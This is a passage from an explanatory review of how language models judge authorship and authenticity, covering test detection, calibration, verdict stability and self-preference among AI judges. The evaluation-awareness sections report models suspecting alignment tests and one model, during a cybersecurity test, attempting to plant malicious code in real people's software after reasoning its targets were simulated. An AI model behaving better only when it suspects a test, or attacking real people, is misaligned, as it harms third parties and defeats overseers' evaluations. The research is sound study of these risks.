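Some people are much better at this than the students in the Turing tests. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by people or by models such as GPT-4o and Claude. The majority vote of five readers who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one article. This was better than most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the researchers had paraphrased the machine text or told the model to make it sound human.

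Voting accounts for part of that success. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 99% of the time. In the 2025 Turing test, by contrast, students who used chatbots more were no better at spotting them. But students who report frequent use may not regularly write with chatbots, and a chat of at most five minutes offers far less evidence than an article.

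### Recognising a test

A situation can also be inauthentic. Researchers often test a model with a simulated user, company or computer system, so the request it receives looks real but is part of the test. A model that suspects it is being tested is judging whether its situation is authentic. Developers care about this because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

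Some tests use real tasks, such as bugs from software projects, just as an inauthentic text can have true content. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 almost never identified transcripts of such tasks as tests when asked about the motivation behind the request, but usually did when asked where the transcript came from. Both answers are reasonable, because the task is practical even though it is being used as a test.

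Li and colleagues scored these judgements against the truth. They collected 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models closed questions about each one. A transcript's score is the share of K questions to which the model gives the answer that indicates a test:

P(eval) = (1/K) Σ_k v_k

where v_k is 1 for such an answer and 0 otherwise. The team chose up to five of 20 questions for each model, using a fifth of the data, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another.

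The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. In an earlier study from 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts and found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

Some of this success may come from incidental differences between the test and real transcripts. In the newer collection, 76% of the test transcripts were chats rather than agent tasks, compared with 56% of those from real use. Labelling every chat a test and every agent task real would give an AUC of about 0.60.

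The style of the assistant's replies also affected the results. When six models judged real-use transcripts generated by one another, all six found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although every transcript was equally real. Further analysis suggested that this was due more to writing style than to differences in users' requests. Who wrote a transcript can therefore mislead a model judging whether it is a test, much as topic can mislead judgements of authorship.

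### Mentioning a test and being able to spot one

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, separated the task from the setting, since either might make a situation seem fake. The researchers summarised tasks from records of their own staff using the coding assistant Claude Code, then had a model act out the same tasks in a simulation. Three Claude models saw a real and a simulated transcript side by side and had to pick which one was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

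The models were much better at recognising the simulation when it gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. They often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive, so they were judging the task more than the setting. More realistic simulations can't fully solve this problem, because nobody yet gives models many such tasks in real life.

Souly and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17.1%. But the Opus preview was slightly better at identifying tests when asked, so a model that mentions tests less often isn't necessarily worse at recognising them. Similarly, a model can react to its own writing without saying that it wrote it.

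To interpret how often a model suspects a test, we also need to know how often it suspects one in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives both rates for GPT-5.2. In two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, the model said it might be in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. Such a statement is therefore strong evidence of a test, but its absence is only weak evidence of real use, because the model made no such statement in most of the test samples.

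Some false alarms in real use are also only partly wrong. When the researchers measured GPT-5.2's ability to detect tests, many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. A real user who poses a riddle to see whether the model can solve it is also testing the model.

### Suspicion in 96% of cases

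AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reviews the institute's pre-release tests of models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

This is a rate of suspicion, not an accuracy. Every case was a test, so a model that always suspected one would have reached 100% without being able to recognise anything. If suspicion is a yes-or-no signal, its AUC follows the same formula as the accuracy of the Turing test judges:

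AUC = ½ + ½ × (rate in tests − rate in real use)

If Mythos 5.2 also considered the possibility in 96% of real conversations, the AUC would be 0.5, no better than guessing. If it did so in 10% of them, the AUC would be 0.93. The 96% figure is consistent with either case, so telling them apart requires data from real use.

A model can also consider that it is being tested without believing it. Souly and colleagues noticed that models often mentioned they might be in a test, then carried on and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Anthropic used a stricter measure, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of transcripts from the company's automated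 audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the company gave little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A model can also be right about one part of a situation and wrong about another. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations, in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In the original incident, the model was in a test, but the people it targeted were real. In the simulations, it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

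## Bias, calibration and the reliability of a model's verdicts

A high average score isn't enough to establish how far to trust a particular verdict. Someone who acts on a model's claim that a letter is forged needs to know how often such claims are right, which depends on how rare forgeries are. They also need to know whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, whether a change of wording would alter the verdict, and whether the model favours some writers, including itself, over others.

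### When forgeries are rare

Suppose a judge correctly classifies 90% of forged texts and 90% of genuine ones, and 1% of the texts it reads are forgeries. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are forgeries, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 genuine texts. Only 90 of its 1,080 accusations are right, or about 8%. In general,

share of accusations that are right = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

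where b is the base rate (the share of texts that are forgeries), s is the share of forgeries that the judge flags, and f is the share of genuine texts that it flags. If half the texts were forgeries, 90% of the same judge's accusations would be right.

Overall accuracy does not show the problem. This judge is 90% accurate, while a program that calls every text genuine is 99% accurate. That program is similar to the one that always answered "no" in Bai and colleagues' test of self-recognition.

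Reducing false positives helps far more than catching more forgeries. If the judge caught every forgery, 9% of its accusations would be right. If it instead flagged only 1% of genuine texts, 48% would be right. If a second judge had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, 45% of the accusations they agreed on would be right. But two language models may well rely on the same misleading cues, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in the inverted Turing test, which would make the gain from a second judge smaller.

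### What calibration measures

A judge is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N verdicts into groups by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were right:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

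where n_m is the number of verdicts in group m. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right (75%), and gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a judge useful. On a balanced test, a judge that guesses and always gives 50% confidence has an ECE of about 0. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), better distinguishes this judge from an accurate one. The guesser scores 0.25, while a judge that is always right and fully confident scores 0.

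Calibration also depends on the base rate. If the judge in the forgery example were calibrated on a balanced test, it would assign 90% confidence to its accusations. In a collection where 1% of the items are forgeries, only 8% of the same judge's accusations would be right.

### Calibration before and after tuning

Next-token training encourages good calibration. Suppose that in contexts a model can't tell apart, the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.7.

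Training on rewards, by contrast, pushes a model towards always giving the answer that is most often right. If "yes" is right 70% of the time, the model answers "yes" with probability p, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest when p is 1, meaning the model always answers "yes". Developers often limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks can reinforce the pressure, because most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

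The best-known early evidence that post-training can worsen calibration comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), in which the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was less so. More recent open models show the same pattern. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning rose from 0.04 in the base model to 0.48 in the tuned one, while accuracy fell only from 49.4% to 47.8%.

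Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the chat format was to blame. They gave multiple-choice questions to the base and tuned versions of six open models, and ran the tuned versions with and without that format. They also measured confidence in several ways. These are the average ECEs over the six models:

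| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about an option | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Tuning caused most of the increase in calibration error, and the chat format added a little. Stated confidence was poorly calibrated even in the base models, and tuning made it worse. For the last three rows, the researchers asked about each of the four options separately, so three quarters of the answers they asked about were wrong. A model that gave every option 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.65. Asking about each option separately may be why the results differ from those of Katherine Tian and colleagues, who found in 2023 that tuned models' stated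 confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities.

It is less clear which stage of post-training is responsible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and found that preference training with DPO harmed calibration much more than supervised tuning did. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found clear overconfidence after instruction tuning, whichever dataset the developers had used. The first study measured confidence in the meaning of an answer and the second used multiple-choice questions, which may explain some of the difference.

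Base models aren't always well calibrated either. In the Mistral study's wider tests, they were well calibrated when they answered mathematics problems immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. Calibration also varies widely among tuned models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical exam questions an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right, compared with only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

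### Restoring calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that moving a model's answer from the assistant's message to the user's message reduced overconfidence without training. The models they tested were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's message, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the measure. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

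The researchers call this an ownership bias, but in the multiple-choice test they inserted every option in turn, whether or not the model would have chosen it. The models were responding to a role label, as they did in the experiments that tested which message a model claims to have written. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the wording may have contributed. Most of the options were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in all of them would have improved the ECE. The models' confidence often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, and moving the answer doesn't necessarily fix that.

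Other remedies change the training. Supervised tuning normally sets a target probability of 1 for the right token, which pushes the model towards certainty. Label smoothing avoids this by setting a lower target, such as 0.9, and sharing the rest among the other tokens. This reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Another approach merges the parameters of the base and tuned models.

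Another option is to use the base model as a guide, as *BaseCal* (2026) does by using internal states to recover the calibration that post-training damaged. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), however, which tested five tuned Qwen3 models, agreement among a model's repeated answers was a better sign of correctness than the base model's confidence.

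A simple formula can convert a model's stated confidence into a more realistic figure if labelled examples are available. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) did this for judgements about texts, such as how polite they are. When GPT-5-mini judged how in control a writer sounded, rescaling based on 1,000 labelled examples cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.624 to 0.005.

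That improvement may be less useful than it looks. The Brier score fell from 0.527 to 0.130, but giving every verdict 15% confidence would score about the same if 15% of them were right. One may therefore learn from the rescaled figures that the model is usually wrong, but not which verdicts to trust. A provenance judge would also need labelled examples that resemble its real cases and include forgeries at a realistic rate.

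### Asking the same question again

A reliable verdict shouldn't depend on chance or on irrelevant details. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability, using terms from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions of a prompt that differ only in irrelevant details.

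The order of the options can change a model's verdict. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models pairs of news summaries in both orders and asked which was better or which the model had written. Reversing the order changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. A judge that guessed at random would change its choice half the time, so Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position. Many researchers average over both orders so that position favours neither text, but this doesn't make the verdict meaningful if the judge has no preference between the texts.

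Repeated runs can also reveal differences that don't show up in a single score. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on 25 solvable problems were too close to separate statistically. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while there were only 16 that Sol solved all three times.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured both kinds of stability on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

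The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and across a family of question variants, they averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

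Scores inevitably fall somewhat when a test requires several right answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. It does better if its errors are concentrated on a few hard questions. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general.

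The exam's method would also apply to judging where a text came from, though the exam doesn't test this directly. A researcher could show a judge a disputed text and a genuine one in both orders, with two phrasings of the question, and count the verdict as right only if all four answers were correct. The score would then reveal when a judge's answers depend on position or wording, which an average could hide.

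### Measuring self-preference

A model's verdicts can be perfectly consistent and still biased. One such bias is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. It matters most when developers use models to rank other models or to choose training data.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured it using conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two answers:

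bias = P(judge picks its own | people prefer its own) − P(judge picks the other | people prefer the other)

When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 cases, or 42.5%. This 52 percentage point difference is the largest among the eight models tested.

But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, and the remaining cases may include many close calls. In one of those cases, GPT-3.5 listed blue objects, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. Any judge might disagree with people about such a pair, whichever model wrote each answer.

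Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's:

excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

On a set of general requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers 39.1% of its vote on average and other models' worse answers about 32%, an excess of 6.8 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, so most of it came from judges that couldn't tell which answer was better. In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment, the excess was negative for both GPT models.

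Some larger models were still clearly biased. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points, though it answered only 58 of them incorrectly.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, controlled for quality by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors, and each ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. Their measure is

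rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the model's bias is +1. All eight models favoured their own answers, with an average bias of +1.22. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was between +0.53 and +0.62.

Using the same standards to write and judge answers might explain this result, though answer quality can't. A model that gives weight to warnings about side effects will include them in its own answers and score other answers higher for including them. It could then favour its own answer without recognising it as its own.

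Bias can persist even when the standard is objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say that failing code would pass when GPT-5 had written it as when an unrelated model had. This could be partly because a model that misses a bug when writing code may also miss it when judging the code. On a test of instruction following, most models' self-preference was much smaller and not statistically significant. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias on that test but did not remove it.

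Not every study finds a bias towards related models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted people's scores and the preferences shared by other judges, and found that judges from three model families showed no preference for answers from their own family.

### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and found that versions that were better at this also preferred their own summaries more strongly. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The team cautioned that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices, which could have pushed both the recognition and preference scores away from 50%.

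Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour text they find easy to predict. The models whose perplexity they could measure generally preferred low-perplexity answers, often more strongly than people did. In four of six models, the relationship was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. The researchers couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, so they didn't test this explanation on the model with the strongest bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) later found correlations of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

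The two causes are hard to separate because a model's own text is usually familiar to it, as the low entropy in *From Simulation to Enaction* suggests, and the model might use that familiarity to recognise it. But the two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | If judges favour familiar text | If judges favour text they take to be their own |
|---|---|---|
| Match the judge's text and another's for quality and perplexity | The preference disappears | The preference remains |
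| Compare two equally good texts by other writers, one much easier to predict | The judge prefers the predictable one | The judge has no preference unless it mistakes one for its own |
| Change the label that tells the judge who wrote a text | The score stays the same | The score changes |

On the first test, Pombal and colleagues found that some bias remained when they matched perplexity, and that it was stronger for outputs the judge recognised. On the second test, Wataoka and colleagues' results favour familiarity as the explanation, though they didn't match the answers for quality.

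The best evidence on the third comes from Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as events and settings, and then rated one another's selections. Every model chose from the same sentences, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had made a selection. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or as another language model's. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 out of 7, and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them.

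A belief about authorship can therefore change a score even when everything else stays the same. This doesn't show that the same belief causes self-preference in unlabelled text. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, by 0.094 positions. But a name is a weaker cue than "your own", because a model may not know its own version name, as with GPT-5 in Bai and colleagues' test.

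Steering Llama 3 8B along Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship direction could be a more direct test. If steering changed the model's quality rating of a text but left the text's perplexity about the same, familiarity couldn't explain the change.

Recognition may matter more for current judges than for those in the early studies, because the best models are now much better at identifying the leading labs' writing. Removing names from answers is a common precaution against favouritism, but it may no longer hide who wrote them from these models.
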